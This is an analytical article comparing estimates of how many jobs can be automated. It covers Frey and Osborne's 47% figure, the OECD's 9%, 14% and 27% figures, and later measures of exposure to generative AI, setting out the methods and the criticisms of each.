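# How many jobs can be automated? The OECD estimates and Frey and Osborne's 47%

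## The 47% estimate: experts judge whole occupations

Since 2013, researchers have tried to estimate how much of today's employment machines could take over, and four figures dominate the discussion. In *The Future of Employment* (2013), economist Carl Benedikt Frey and machine-learning researcher Michael Osborne, both at the University of Oxford, put 47% of US employment at high risk of computerisation. The other three figures are lower and came from the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries. *The Risk of Automation for Jobs in OECD Countries* (Arntz, Gregory and Zierahn, 2016), which the OECD funded and published, gave 9%. The OECD's *Policy Brief on the Future of Work* (2018) gave 14%, and the organisation published a figure of 27% in 2023.

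The four percentages measure different things. An occupation is a category of work in official statistics, such as "retail salesperson". A job is one person's work, which can differ from other people's work in the same occupation. A task is a single activity within a job, such as advising a customer. Automatability is the estimated technical possibility that machines could do a job or occupation, regardless of cost, law or demand. In the 47%, 9% and 14% estimates, "high risk" means an automatability score of at least about 70%. The 27% estimate is based on a different definition of high risk.

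The estimates also use different data. Frey and Osborne used O*NET, a US government database that describes the skills, abilities and tasks of each occupation. Their approach is occupation-based, so every cashier in the country has the same automatability. The 9% and 14% estimates take a task-based approach, which gives each worker a separate score. They use PIAAC, the OECD's Survey of Adult Skills, in which individual workers report what they do. Stephany and Lorenz (2021), in *The Future of Employment Revisited*, used its answers on how often workers do 39 tasks, from "never" to "on a daily basis".

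### How Frey and Osborne reached 47%

The 2010 version of O*NET covers 903 occupations. US employment statistics use somewhat broader categories, with accountants and auditors sharing one, for example. Frey and Osborne therefore averaged the O*NET values of occupations with the same statistical code and dropped codes without data. That left 702 occupations with 138.44 million jobs, about 97% of US employment.

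Frey and Osborne judged occupations at a workshop in Oxford's Engineering Sciences Department with a group of machine-learning researchers, whose number they do not give. They read O*NET's job descriptions and task lists and asked whether each occupation's tasks could "be sufficiently specified, conditional on the availability of big data", for "state of the art computer-controlled equipment" to perform them. They gave an occupation a 1 only if they considered all of its tasks automatable, allowing for some simplification of the work, and otherwise a 0. They kept labels for the 70 occupations they felt most confident about. Cashiers, taxi drivers and accountants were among the 37 labelled 1, and surgeons, lawyers, plumbers and waiters were among the 33 labelled 0.

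To extend these labels to the other 632 occupations, Frey and Osborne had to describe all the occupations in the same terms. They argued that, given enough data, engineers could already automate almost any task that did not run into one of three bottlenecks. They therefore described each occupation with nine O*NET variables that represent these bottlenecks.

| Bottleneck | The difficulty as Frey and Osborne saw it in 2013 | O*NET variables |
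|---|---|---|
| Perception and manipulation | Recognising and handling irregular objects in cluttered places; recovering from mistakes such as a dropped object | Finger dexterity; manual dexterity; cramped work space |
| Creative intelligence | Stating what makes a new idea valuable, since mere novelty is easy to generate | Originality; fine arts |
| Social intelligence | Reading and answering human emotion in real time; common-sense knowledge | Social perceptiveness; negotiation; persuasion; assisting and caring for others |

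For eight of the nine variables, Frey and Osborne used O*NET's rating of the level an occupation requires. On the manual dexterity scale, screwing in a light bulb is an example of a low level and performing open-heart surgery is an example of a high one. The ninth variable, cramped work space, measures how often people in the occupation work in such spaces.

Each occupation is now a list of nine numbers, *x*, and 70 of the lists carry a 1 or a 0. A Gaussian process classifier, the statistical model the authors chose, estimates a hidden score *f*(*x*) for every occupation on the assumption that occupations with similar numbers have similar scores. A labelled occupation pulls the scores of its neighbours up or down. An occupation that resembles none of the labelled ones stays near zero. The logistic function then turns the score into a probability:

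P(automatable) = 1 / (1 + e^(−*f*))

A score of 0 gives 50%, a score of about 0.85 gives 70%, and a score of 3 gives 95%. The model averages over a range of plausible values for *f* to get the final probability. It also assigns probabilities to the 70 labelled occupations, and these can contradict their labels.

To check the model, Frey and Osborne trained it on a random half of the labels, had it predict the other half, and repeated this 100 times. They report an average AUC of 0.894. AUC is the chance that the model ranks a randomly chosen occupation labelled 1 above a randomly chosen occupation labelled 0, so a perfect model scores 1 and random guessing scores 0.5. Ordinary logistic regression, which allows only straight-line effects of the nine variables on *f*, scored 0.827.

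Frey and Osborne classed occupations with a probability of automation above 70% as high risk and those below 30% as low risk, then added up how many people worked in each group in 2010. The high-risk group held 47% of employment, the medium group 19% and the low group 33%. Telemarketers scored 99%, cashiers 97% and heavy truck drivers 79%, while physicians and surgeons scored 0.4%. The 47% includes everyone in a high-risk occupation, so all carpenters count, at 72%, just as all telemarketers do.

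The share of workers at high risk therefore depends a good deal on the cut-off, and nothing in the method favours 70% over 50% or 90%. *Behind the headline number* (Coelli and Borland, 2019) calculates that 64% of US workers are at high risk with a cut-off of 50%, and 31% with a cut-off of 90%.

### What the authors claimed and how others used the number

Frey and Osborne estimated what machines could do "from a technological capabilities point of view", over "some unspecified number of years, perhaps a decade or two". They said they were not trying to estimate how many jobs employers would actually automate. Their calculation leaves out wages, equipment prices, regulation, public resistance and any new jobs that technology might create, so the 47% is not a forecast of unemployment.

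The time horizon is the weakest part of the estimate. The workshop's question was about equipment that was state of the art in 2013 and set no date by which jobs would be automated. The "decade or two" appears only in the interpretation of the results. Frey and Osborne also suggested reading the probability scale as "a rough timeline", with high-scoring occupations going first. This seems unsupported, because a score of 95% is the model's confidence that an occupation belongs with those labelled automatable, not a measure of how soon it will be automated. They also interpreted the clustering of scores near 0 and 100% as two waves of automation with a plateau between them. Coelli and Borland, both economists at the University of Melbourne, think the clustering is much more likely a by-product of fitting a logistic model to evenly split yes-or-no labels.

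Frey and Osborne have not been consistent about whether their study was a prediction. Osborne and Frey (2018) wrote in *Automation and the future of work*, "Our study wasn't even a prediction". Two years later Frey told the New Statesman that it was "the most methodologically solid prediction out there", though in the same interview he distinguished jobs at risk from jobs that will be automated.

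Most readers dropped the distinction. The New Statesman introduced the study as a "startling prediction", and the think tank ITIF (2022) judged it as a forecast that had not come true after nine years. Even Stephany and Lorenz, who know the method well, summarise it as an estimate that half of US employment "will be automated" within 20 years. Fortune (2023) traced the current fear of AI's effects on society back to the 47%. The abstract of the peer-reviewed version, *The future of employment* (2016), no longer mentions the figure, but by then it was already being widely repeated. The University of Oxford's *Informing policy by raising awareness of the societal and economic effects*, a case study of the paper's influence, records that the BBC used the scores in 2015 to build a "Will a robot take your job?" web page, which drew 1.3 million views on its first day. President Obama's Council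 of Economic Advisers used the scores too.

Other researchers applied the method to other countries. Pajarinen and Rouvinen estimated about 35% for Finland, and Brzeski and Burk estimated 59% for Germany. Stephany and Lorenz cite a figure of 54% for Austria, and Walsh (2017), in *Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment*, cites 40% for Australia, 69% for India and 77% for China. For Britain, Frey and Osborne's own figure was 35%, according to Fortune (2016), while the Bank of England's chief economist, Andrew Haldane, spoke of up to 15 million jobs, close to half the total. Studies that reuse the Oxford scores don't independently confirm the US result, because they rely on the same labels and would repeat any errors in them. Their results differ from the US figure mainly because the mix of occupations differs.

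### Are the 70 labels right?

Coelli and Borland direct most of their criticism at the labels. Their best example is accountants and auditors, for whom O*NET lists 17 tasks, including interviewing workers, conferring with company officials and supervising audits. The workshop labelled the occupation 1, which by its rule means that machines could do all 17 tasks. The model then scored it at 94%. Coelli and Borland suspect that the participants knew too little about what accountants do. Frey and Osborne also don't explain how they combined the participants' opinions into a single label.

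Frey and Osborne offer a partial reply in *Generative AI and the Future of Work*, their 2023 reappraisal. They argue that checking tasks one by one is misleading because engineers usually automate work by reorganising it. The lamplighter's occupation, for example, disappeared without anyone building a robot that could carry a ladder and climb a lamppost. This is a fair point about automation, and the 2013 labels did allow for simplified tasks. But it also means that each label rests on a guess about how someone might reorganise the work, and nobody else can check those guesses because the 2013 paper doesn't give them for each occupation.

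The phrase "conditional on the availability of big data" causes a second problem, because participants had to take the information as given when gathering information is a large part of many skilled occupations. Coelli and Borland counted 13 occupations labelled automatable that involve professional or similar non-routine mental work. O*NET rates "getting information" as average or above average in importance for 12 of them.

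In 2017 Toby Walsh, a computer scientist at UNSW Sydney, asked 200 AI researchers and 101 robotics researchers which of the same 70 occupations were at risk of automation within two decades. The AI researchers chose 31.1 on average and the robotics researchers 29.0, compared with 37 in the Oxford study. Answers varied widely, with a standard deviation of more than 10 occupations in both groups. The comparison is loose because the Oxford question did not specify a period, and Walsh did not rerun the model to see how the 47% would change. Still, the result suggests that the Oxford labels tend to overstate the risk. The survey also counts against one of Coelli and Borland's explanations, that technologists naturally overrate technology, because the 473 lay readers who completed it gave higher numbers than either group of experts.

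Another of their objections seems to me overstated by its own evidence, or at least by the regression tables that accompany it.

Coelli and Borland found that, across all occupations, higher dexterity requirements go with higher scores, although they should lower an occupation's score if dexterity is a bottleneck. But manual occupations also tend to need little originality or persuasion, which pushes their scores up. When Coelli and Borland fitted a simpler model to the 70 labels with all nine variables together, manual dexterity and cramped work space lowered the odds that an occupation was labelled automatable, as the theory predicts, while finger dexterity and negotiation raised them. These results are mixed, and with 70 data points and overlapping variables, they don't clearly refute the idea that dexterity is a bottleneck.

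Some individual scores remain hard to defend. Brandes and Wattenhofer (2016), in *Opening the Frey/Osborne Black Box*, singled out the 96% score for compensation and benefits managers. In Frey and Osborne's list, human resources managers score 0.6%, and specialists in compensation, benefits and job analysis score 47%.

Frey and Osborne's main defence is the test with hidden labels. In 2018 they pointed out that the model mostly predicts these labels correctly, and they took this as support for its confident scores. They also use the example of waiters to argue that the model corrects human mistakes. The workshop labelled waiters not automatable, but the model gave them a 94% probability of automation, and in 2016 Eatsa, a restaurant chain without waiters, opened.

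The AUC of 0.894 is good evidence that the participants applied some steady standard, because no model could have predicted the hidden half of their labels from the other half if they had labelled at random. It doesn't show that the standard was correct. Suppose the participants underestimated how hard financial work is to automate. They would have given a 1 to accountants, credit analysts, loan officers, insurance underwriters, claims adjusters and tax examiners, as in fact they did. If the accountants' label were hidden, the model would recover it from the other five, whether or not a machine can do an audit. The University of Oxford's case study fairly describes the test as establishing that the results are "at least self-consistent".

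The test also doesn't cover the difficult cases. Frey and Osborne chose the 70 occupations because they felt sure of them, so the hidden labels were easy ones too, and no one has comparable labels for the remaining 632. The waiters example supports the model less than it seems to, because one restaurant chain shows only that some restaurants can do without waiters, not that the whole occupation can be automated. If the workshop participants were wrong about waiters, they were wrong about an occupation they had felt confident about. The model also contradicted the label for hunters and trappers, giving them a 77% probability of automation, but Frey and Osborne don't discuss this example.

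Two other objections do not depend on the labels. Arntz, Gregory and Zierahn argued that people in the same occupation do different tasks, and Coelli and Borland compared the scores with later changes in employment.

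## The 9% and 14% estimates: workers report their tasks

Frey and Osborne gave every bookkeeper in the United States a score of 98%, including those who spend much of their day with clients and colleagues. Melanie Arntz, Terry Gregory and Ulrich Zierahn, economists at the German research institute ZEW, considered this a major flaw in the 47% estimate, and the OECD commissioned them to make a new one. In *The Risk of Automation for Jobs in OECD Countries*, they kept Frey and Osborne's scores as their only information about what machines can do, but used the PIAAC survey to calculate a separate score for each worker.

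### How the ZEW economists reached 9%

They first had to match the two sources. Frey and Osborne scored 702 detailed occupations, but the PIAAC data give a US worker's occupation only as a 2-digit code from the international classification, and one such code covers many of the 702. Arntz, Gregory and Zierahn therefore couldn't tell which score belonged to which worker. They used an iterative procedure:

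1. Copy each worker once for every score the worker might have, and give the copies equal weights that add up to one.
2. Fit a regression that predicts the score from the worker's survey answers.
3. Give more weight to the copies whose score lies close to the prediction, and less to the others.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the weights stop changing.

This is a reasonable way to handle missing information, but it resolves the uncertainty about each worker's occupation partly by assuming the regression is right.

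The regression uses the logistic function from the 2013 study, with *f* now a simple weighted sum:

*f* = b₀ + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + …

Each *x* is a fact about the worker or the job, and each *b* is the estimated effect of that fact. Most of the facts are about tasks, and the rest include sex, age, education, literacy, income and the size of the firm. For the tasks, the economists turned each answer about how often a worker did one into a number (1/30 for "less than once a month", for example), then divided it by the worker's total to get a rough share of working time.

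Workers who spent more time influencing people, giving presentations, reading books or programming tended to have lower scores, while those who spent more time selling, exchanging information or using their fingers and hands tended to have higher ones. Only 9% of US workers had a predicted score of at least 70%, and the median was 35%.

Arntz, Gregory and Zierahn then applied the US regression to 20 other countries, assuming that workers who gave the same answers had equally automatable jobs in every country. The average across all 21 countries was also 9%, with a range from 6% in South Korea and Estonia to 12% in Austria, Germany and Spain. Countries that had invested more in information technology tended to have lower percentages. The economists suggest that these countries may already have automated some of the easier tasks, in which case a high national figure partly reflects automation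 that is possible but hasn't happened yet.

They illustrate their argument with two occupations. Only 24% of bookkeeping, accounting and auditing clerks do their job without group work or face-to-face contact. The share is 4% among retail salespeople, whom Frey and Osborne scored at 92%. These figures come from a different US survey with more detailed occupation codes. They show that many people in high-scoring occupations deal with other people, but they don't show what scores the regression gives those workers.

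A year later, Arntz, Gregory and Zierahn-Weilage compared the two approaches using the same US data in *Revisiting the Risk of Automation* (2017). The share at high risk was 38% when they estimated risk by occupation and 9% when they estimated it by individual job. Allowing workers in the same occupation to differ therefore accounts for about 29 of the 38 percentage points between the 47% and the 9%. The other 9 points presumably come from the change of data and the coarser occupation codes.

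### How the OECD reached 14%

Nedelkoska and Quintini (2018), in *Automation, skills use and training*, stayed closer to the original study. They started with Canada, where PIAAC has 4-digit occupation codes, which made the matching much more precise. According to Quintini (2019), in *Automation, Skills Use and Training*, they found the original study's occupations in the Canadian data and looked for survey questions that matched Frey and Osborne's bottlenecks. They then estimated how workers' answers relate to the 70 original yes-or-no labels, and used the result to predict scores for workers in 32 countries.

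On average, 14% of jobs scored above 70%. IZA World of Labor (2018), an online economics publication, puts this at over 66 million workers. A further 32% of jobs scored between 50% and 70%. Nedelkoska and Quintini expected many of those jobs to change considerably but not disappear.

The 47% is for the US alone, while the 14% that people often compare it with is an average for 32 countries. The 2018 study's estimate for the US is 10%.

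| Share of jobs at high risk | Frey and Osborne | Arntz, Gregory and Zierahn | Nedelkoska and Quintini |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 47% | 9% | 10% |
| United Kingdom | 35% | 10% | 12% |
| Norway | – | 10% | 6% |
| Slovakia | – | 11% | 33% |
| Average of the countries studied | – | 9% | 14% |

The two later studies agree closely on the US, but their estimates for Slovakia differ by a factor of three, and Norway goes from slightly above average to the bottom of the range. I wouldn't put much weight on either ranking of countries. The agreement on the US is also weaker confirmation than it looks, because both studies rely on the same survey and, directly or indirectly, on the same 70 labels.

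### Task variation or statistical smoothing?

Arntz, Gregory and Zierahn attribute the low US figure to differences between workers in the same occupation. But a regression can produce a similarly low figure even if those workers all do the same tasks.

Suppose half of all jobs score 0.90 and half score 0.10, so 50% of jobs are above the high-risk cut-off of 0.70. If a researcher predicts these scores from survey answers that only partly distinguish the two groups, the best predictions lie closer to the overall average. Suppose they average 0.66 for the first group and 0.34 for the second, and are normally distributed around those values with a standard deviation of 0.05. The overall mean is still 0.50, but a job in the first group now counts as high risk only if its prediction is more than 0.04, or 0.8 standard deviations, above the group's average. About 21% of the group's predictions are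 that high, so the share of all jobs at high risk falls from 50% to about 11%. With a cut-off of 0.60, it would be about 44%.

The jobs in this example are the same, but because of the cut-off, a moderate shift in their scores causes a very large change in the headline number. In the 2018 study, too, lowering the cut-off from 70% to 50% raises the share of jobs above it from 14% to 46%.

Task variation can explain only a limited part of the real fall, at least if an occupation's score is the average of its workers' scores. No worker can score more than 100%, so if retail salespeople average 92%, at most 27% of them can score below 70%. If more did, the others couldn't bring the average up to 92%. For bookkeepers, who average 98%, the maximum is 7%. Coelli and Borland calculated that 31% of US workers are in occupations that score above 90%, and by the same arithmetic at least two-thirds of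 those workers must score above 70%. That group alone is about 21% of the US workforce, more than twice the ZEW figure.

The ZEW economists could object that the occupation scores are themselves too high. Arnold, Arntz and colleagues (2018) argue in *No need for automation angst but automation policies* that workers specialise in niches that are hard to automate, and that a description of a representative worker misses these niches. This may well be true, but the regression can't establish it, because those scores are its only evidence of what can be automated. A regression of this kind also reproduces the average of the scores it is fitted to. It lowers the high scores and raises the low ones, which doesn't correct a general overestimate.

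The consultancy PwC tested the ZEW method directly. For PwC's *Will robots steal our jobs?* (2017), its analysts reproduced the ZEW results and then reran the procedure with different sets of predictors. The better a set predicted Frey and Osborne's scores, the more jobs came out above 70%. They concluded that the low share was "an artefact" of the model, and their own preferred algorithm put 38% of US jobs and 30% of UK jobs at high risk. (This 38% is a job-level estimate and has nothing to do with the occupation-level 38% in the 2017 ZEW paper.)

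I think PwC is right that the 9% depends on how well the regression predicts, but this doesn't make 38% correct. A model that predicted the occupation scores perfectly would give every bookkeeper 98% again, which is what the ZEW economists object to. When a worker's predicted score differs from the occupation's score, the worker may be unusual or the model may be missing something. Nobody has independent scores for individual jobs, so we can't tell which.

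Stephany and Lorenz collected new labels by asking 35 Austrian researchers and company representatives about the country's most common occupations, then linked the answers to individual workers in PIAAC. When they used only the occupations on which at least 75% of the experts agreed, coded as yes or no, the predicted scores formed two peaks, with a large high-risk group. When they used the experts' average opinion on each occupation, coded as a fraction between 0 and 1, the scores formed a single peak in the middle. Both models allowed workers in the same occupation to differ, so this variation can't explain the difference between the two results.

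In 2021, Stephany and Lorenz concluded that earlier studies disagreed mainly because of the choice of model, rather than task variation. In the 2023 version, published with Jan Kluge, they concluded more cautiously that both matter. This caution seems justified, because their second model also included occupations that divided the experts, such as shop sales assistants at 0.42, so some of the movement towards the middle was already in the data. A yes-or-no model also gives middling scores if its predictors are weak, and Nedelkoska and Quintini still got 10% for the US using yes-or-no labels.

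I suspect smoothing accounts for more of the gap than task variation does, although no study has measured how much each contributes. This doesn't make the 47% estimate reliable, because it still depends on the labels.

A better argument for a low figure comes from a study that didn't use the Oxford labels. Dengler and Matthes, whose work Stephany and Lorenz summarise, calculated what share of each German occupation's tasks is routine and found that 15% of workers were in jobs at high risk. Their result supports the claim that most occupations include tasks that are hard to automate. But they too used descriptions of whole occupations, so the result reveals little about differences between workers. Their definition of routine tasks also dates from 2006, so Frey and Osborne would say it leaves out much of what machine learning can do.

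### Frey and Osborne's reply

Osborne and Frey responded to both studies in April 2018. They accepted that data on individual workers have advantages, but found it hard to believe that truck drivers differ enough from one another to explain a fall from 47% to 14%. They wrote that the job of a cashier or taxi driver is essentially the same everywhere. They asked the OECD to publish the distribution of scores within each occupation. The OECD had reported its results only for broad occupational groups, so in their view two or three occupations could account for the entire 14%.

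More than two years later, Frey was still waiting. "They don't show a single plot or figure on that", he says in the interview *Carl Benedikt Frey* (Williams, 2020), adding that this was the paper's key argument. The OECD did not comment before the interview appeared.

Frey's complaint seems largely correct. Quintini showed in 2019 that workers in the same occupation do different tasks in different countries, and that this explains about half of the differences in automatability between Canada and other countries. But this doesn't show how much the tasks of truck drivers within the US differ, or that such differences explain the gap between the OECD estimates and the 47%. The bookkeeper and retail figures are more relevant, but they measure contact with people, not automatability.

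Osborne and Frey also argued that their model is more accurate because it predicted hidden labels substantially better than the OECD's simpler linear model, as measured by AUC. This comparison is less decisive than they suggest, because the labels describe whole occupations. If workers in an occupation differ, their individual answers will predict its label less well than an occupational average would, even when the model treats each worker correctly.

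Their third argument was historical. Over 40% of American workers were in agriculture in 1900 and fewer than 2% are now, so they thought 47% was not absurd and 9% and 14% were "extremely low". I don't find this a convincing test of the estimates, because it shows that very large changes are possible over a century, but not which of today's jobs machines could do.

### Do the low estimates understate the risk?

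Osborne and Frey objected that the ZEW regression includes workers' sex, age, education and income. They wrote that it implies a female taxi driver with a PhD is less likely to be replaced by a self-driving car than a man who has driven a taxi for decades.

The published coefficients partly support them. For a worker with a score of 50%, being a woman lowers the score by less than one point, while having a degree instead of the lowest level of education lowers it to about 38%. Spending one standard deviation more time on influencing people, which has the largest effect of any task on this measure, lowers it only to about 46%. So education has a large effect on an estimate that is supposed to be based on tasks.

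Education and income may reflect differences in tasks that the survey questions miss. Two accountants may both say they solve complex problems every day, but the better-paid one may have harder problems. However, the regression can't separate this effect from the tendency of less educated people to work in high-scoring occupations. I would therefore be careful with the ZEW finding that 44% of US workers who left school after lower secondary education are at high risk of automation, compared with almost none of those with a degree.

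The traits probably matter less for the headline number. Osborne and Frey suggested that the OECD found a larger share of jobs at high risk because it left out demographic variables. For the US, though, the estimate was 10% without them and 9% with them.

The bookkeeper and retail examples rest on the doubtful assumption that a job is hard to automate if it involves other people. A shop assistant who talks to customers all day could still lose the job if those customers are happy to order from a website. Frey and Osborne's 92% estimate for retail salespeople also already accounts for persuasion and social perceptiveness, at least for the occupation as a whole.

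Arntz, Gregory and Zierahn reply that earlier research found interactive tasks less likely to be automated, and that people may still prefer human service in areas such as nursing. The second point is about demand, which these estimates are supposed to leave out. But the objection weakens the examples more than the 9%, because in the regression selling raises a worker's score, negotiating has no clear effect, and cooperating with colleagues makes almost no difference. The tasks involving other people that lower the score are mainly influencing, presenting and training.

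I think the most important objection is that partly automating jobs can still eliminate some of them. If software takes over half the work of ten clerks, none of the ten jobs is fully automatable, but the employer may need only five clerks. Employers can also rearrange the work to suit the machine. Osborne and Frey give the example of farm labourers, whose tasks in 1900 varied with soil and weather. Nearly all of them eventually worked with tractors anyway. Differences between workers today may therefore offer less protection from automation than the task-based approach implies.

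The ZEW economists reply that the remaining work can grow, because workers move to tasks that the machines don't do and lower costs can increase demand for the product. Arntz, Gregory and Zierahn cite research by Alexandra Spitz-Oener, who found that earlier computerisation mostly changed the tasks within occupations rather than the number of people in each. Whether the employer in the example keeps five clerks or ten depends on how much more work there is for them, which none of the three estimates includes.

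## The 27% estimate and generative AI: experts rate skills

The 9% and 14% estimates both depended on the 70 labels from Frey and Osborne's workshop. The OECD's next estimate used new judgements. In 2021, Lassébie and Quintini asked experts from several fields of AI research how far machines could replicate each of 98 skills and abilities, and they published the results in *What skills and abilities can automation technologies replicate* (2022). The estimate became widely known a year later, when *Artificial intelligence and jobs* (Green, 2023), a chapter of the OECD's annual Employment Outlook, reported that the occupations at highest risk of automation accounted for 27% of employment.

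### What "highest risk" means here

Lassébie and Quintini gave each occupation the average rating of its skills, weighted by how important O*NET considers each skill in that occupation:

score = (w₁r₁ + w₂r₂ + … + w₉₈r₉₈) / (w₁ + w₂ + … + w₉₈)

Each *r* is the experts' average rating of a skill, and each *w* is the skill's importance. Scores can range from 0 to 5. The economists then ranked the occupations and counted the top quarter as at highest risk.

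That last step largely determines the headline number. If every occupation employed the same number of people, the top quarter would hold exactly 25% of workers. The share is 27% because the occupations in the group are, on average across countries, slightly larger than the rest. Better technology wouldn't necessarily change the share. If the experts had rated every skill one point higher, every occupation's score would have risen by one point, the ranking would have stayed the same, and 27% of workers would still be in the highest-risk group.

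So the 27% does not mean that the risk has doubled since the OECD's 14% estimate. The 14% is the share of jobs above a fixed cut-off, so it could have been anywhere from 0 to 100%. The newer method also returns to occupation averages, which the ZEW economists had objected to in the 47% estimate.

Green consistently writes "highest risk", but the difference between "highest" and "high" is easy to miss, even inside the OECD. *Reaping and Sharing the Benefits of AI in the Workforce* (Pearson, 2025), a slide presentation by a senior OECD official, described 27% of employment as "at high risk of automation". A committee of the Council of Europe's parliamentary assembly kept "highest" when it cited the figure in a draft resolution in September 2026 (PACE, 2026). The experts' ratings were five years old by then.

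Some press reports gave a different definition altogether. According to RTÉ's *27% of jobs at high risk from AI revolution* (2023), the jobs at highest risk were those using more than 25 of the 100 skills and abilities that experts considered easy to automate. Green's notes to the figures define the group as the top quartile of average ratings and set no minimum number of skills. RTÉ's version also conflicts with the original results. Lassébie and Quintini found that only 18 to 27% of the skills and abilities required in the highest-risk occupations were highly automatable. Since 18% of 98 is about 18, some of these occupations would fail a test that demanded more than 25. (The 27% in that range is a share of skills, and its match with the share of employment is a coincidence.)

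The working paper gives the share of employment as 28%. Green explains in an endnote that Lassébie and Quintini included more countries, some of them outside the OECD.

The skills finding is more informative than the headline. Even in the occupations at the top of the OECD ranking, about three-quarters or more of the required skills were not highly automatable. Lassébie and Quintini concluded that these jobs would change and workers would need retraining, but that the jobs would not disappear completely. This is reasonable for an occupation as a whole, though some workers can still lose their jobs to partial automation.

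An average can also hide bottlenecks. If all skills are equally important, an occupation with every skill rated 3 gets the same score of 3 as an occupation with half its skills rated 5 and half rated 1. In the second occupation, an employer could use machines for half the skills but would still need people for the other half.

Construction and extraction ranked highest for automation risk, together with farming, fishing and forestry. Production and transport followed, while management and community and social service work ranked lowest. Hungary, Slovakia and the Czech Republic had the largest shares of employment in the highest-risk group, and Luxembourg, the United Kingdom and Sweden had the smallest. The method applies the same American job descriptions to every country, so these differences reflect only each country's mix of occupations. Slovakia's share was also far above average in the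 2018 study, which used different data and so gives some independent support for its ranking here.

### Which bottlenecks have weakened?

The experts answered the OECD survey a year before November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, a chatbot built on a large language model (LLM). In their 2023 reappraisal, Frey and Osborne asked whether they too had underestimated what machines would soon be able to do, and reexamined their three bottlenecks.

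Frey and Osborne thought social intelligence had become much less of an obstacle to automation when people don't meet in person. They wrote that, as a general rule, AI can potentially automate a task that someone can do remotely. Walmart was already using AI to negotiate prices with some suppliers. They expected telemarketers, travel agents and call centre operators to disappear, but thought humans would keep handling long-standing relationships, because these depend on trust and LLMs make things up.

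For creative intelligence, they distinguished recombining existing ideas, which AI now did well, from making conceptual leaps. Their example of a leap was *Fountain*, the porcelain urinal that Marcel Duchamp presented as art, and they asked what prompt he could have given an AI to produce it. If the goal is something entirely new, nobody can tell the system in advance what to optimise.

Perception and manipulation had changed least. Robots worked well in warehouses, where engineers can simplify the surroundings. Public roads have too many rare events for the training data to cover, and a mistake can kill someone. Frey and Osborne therefore expected automation to stay mainly in structured environments for the time being.

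Frey and Osborne didn't recalculate the 47%. They wrote that the potential scope of automation had expanded, so repeating the 2013 exercise would presumably produce a higher figure, but they gave no number. They also described the 47% as the share of jobs "exposed" to machine learning and robotics, which blurs the difference between jobs that machines could do and jobs that machines might only affect.

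Frey and Osborne thought it was a mistake to treat generative AI, in its current form, as an automation technology. A person still had to write the prompt, choose among the results and usually edit them. They expected generative AI to work more like satellite navigation in the taxi trade, which allowed drivers who didn't know the streets to compete with those who did. When Uber entered a city, drivers' hourly earnings fell by about 10%. Early experiments with generative AI fitted this comparison. In one, customer service agents with an AI assistant became 14% more productive, and novices gained the most.

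Frey and Osborne accepted that making work easier can be a step towards automating it. Electric street lights at first only simplified the lamplighter's job, because someone still had to switch on each lamp. Control from substations later removed most of the need for lamplighters. But they thought a similar shift from simplifying work to automating it was unlikely for generative AI in the near future, because they expected diminishing returns from larger models and thought LLMs might never be much more capable than the models of 2023.

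This expectation has held up poorly, at least for programming. Frey and Osborne rated software engineers as low risk in 2013, and in 2023 they wrote that GitHub's Copilot, a coding assistant, wouldn't replace coders. In July 2026 Jarred Sumner described in *Rewriting Bun in Rust* how Anthropic's model Claude translated about 535,000 lines of code into another programming language in 11 days. One engineer still supervised the work, but supervising a project of this size is very different from editing a few suggested lines. The example fits better with their prediction that AI would do best when people know what to optimise, because the new program had to behave like the old one, which made the goal unusually clear.

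Driving is a good test of the physical bottleneck because Frey and Osborne discussed it at length. In 2023 they knew of robotaxi trials in several cities but expected deployment to be limited to lower-stakes settings. Fortune reported that by November 2026, Waymo's driverless cars were giving more than half a million rides a week on ordinary city streets. That month, California barred the cars from freeways after several entered a construction closure. The bottleneck has weakened more than Frey and Osborne expected, but unusual situations still cause the kind of trouble they described. Success in driving doesn't show that a robot could do a plumber's work, which requires handling objects in cramped and unfamiliar places.

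### From automatability to exposure

Since 2023 most new estimates have measured exposure, the overlap between what a job requires and what AI can do. High exposure may mean that AI will replace the worker or help the worker do more.

Green's chapter also contains a second ranking that is almost the reverse of the first. Managers, chief executives, business professionals and engineers are among the most exposed to AI, while cleaners, farm labourers and kitchen assistants are among the least. This second ranking uses a measure of progress in AI between 2010 and 2015, when AI advanced most in abilities such as memorising and ordering information. Managers need those abilities, but they also need others that the OECD's experts considered hard to automate. The 27% estimate also covers robotics, which raises the scores of manual occupations.

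Eloundou, Manning and colleagues, most of whom worked at OpenAI, published an early measure of exposure to generative AI in *GPTs are GPTs* (2023). They took 19,265 tasks from O*NET and counted a task as exposed if an LLM, or software built on one, could at least halve the time a person needs for it. Human raters and OpenAI's GPT-4 both judged the tasks. By these ratings, about 80% of US workers were in occupations with at least 10% of tasks exposed, and about 19% were in occupations with at least half exposed.

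The second figure depends heavily on assumptions about future software. In the human ratings, only 3% of workers had more than half of their tasks exposed to an LLM alone. With other generative models and additional software, the share rose to as much as 49%. Eloundou and colleagues also estimate that LLMs and the software built on them could speed up 47 to 56% of all tasks. This 47% is unrelated to Frey and Osborne's, which is a share of workers.

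The International Labour Organization (ILO), a United Nations agency, published a global index in 2025. For *Generative AI and jobs*, ILO researchers asked 1,640 workers in Poland about the potential for automating 2,861 tasks, then compared the answers with international experts' views. According to Párraga Pérez (2025), who summarised the study for a European Union website, about 25% of workers worldwide are in occupations with some exposure to generative AI, but only 3.3% are in the most exposed category. Clerical workers are the most exposed. eTrade for all reports that the share of workers with some exposure is 34% in high-income countries and about 11% in low-income ones.

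These estimates may even understate the differences between countries. Gmyrek, Viollaz and Winkler found that workers in developing countries do far fewer of the analytical tasks that generative AI affects, even when their occupation counts as highly exposed. The ZEW economists had already pointed out that tasks vary among workers in the same occupation, and this finding shows that they also vary between countries.

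In 2026 the OECD introduced another approach, the AI Capability Gap index. It compares what AI can currently do with what an occupation requires in nine areas, including language, problem-solving, social interaction and manipulation. A small gap means high exposure. InvestmentNews' *OECD maps AI's biggest job risks* (2026) lists the gaps for broad occupational groups: 0.8 for office and administrative support, 2.0 for production, 2.5 for food preparation and serving, 5.8 for legal work and 6.4 for community and social service. Bookkeeping clerks and data entry workers have a gap close to zero.

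### How the ranking changed

ILO's *Workers' exposure to AI* (2026) compares several measures with wages across US occupations. Frey and Osborne's scores have a correlation of −0.56 with wages, so lower-paid occupations tend to have higher scores. For the scores of Eloundou and colleagues, the correlation is +0.42. (A correlation can range from −1 to +1, and 0 means no linear relationship.)

| Measure | What it scores | Most affected | Least affected |
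|---|---|---|---|
| Frey and Osborne | Whole occupations, from 70 labels | Telemarketers, bookkeepers, cashiers | Physicians and surgeons |
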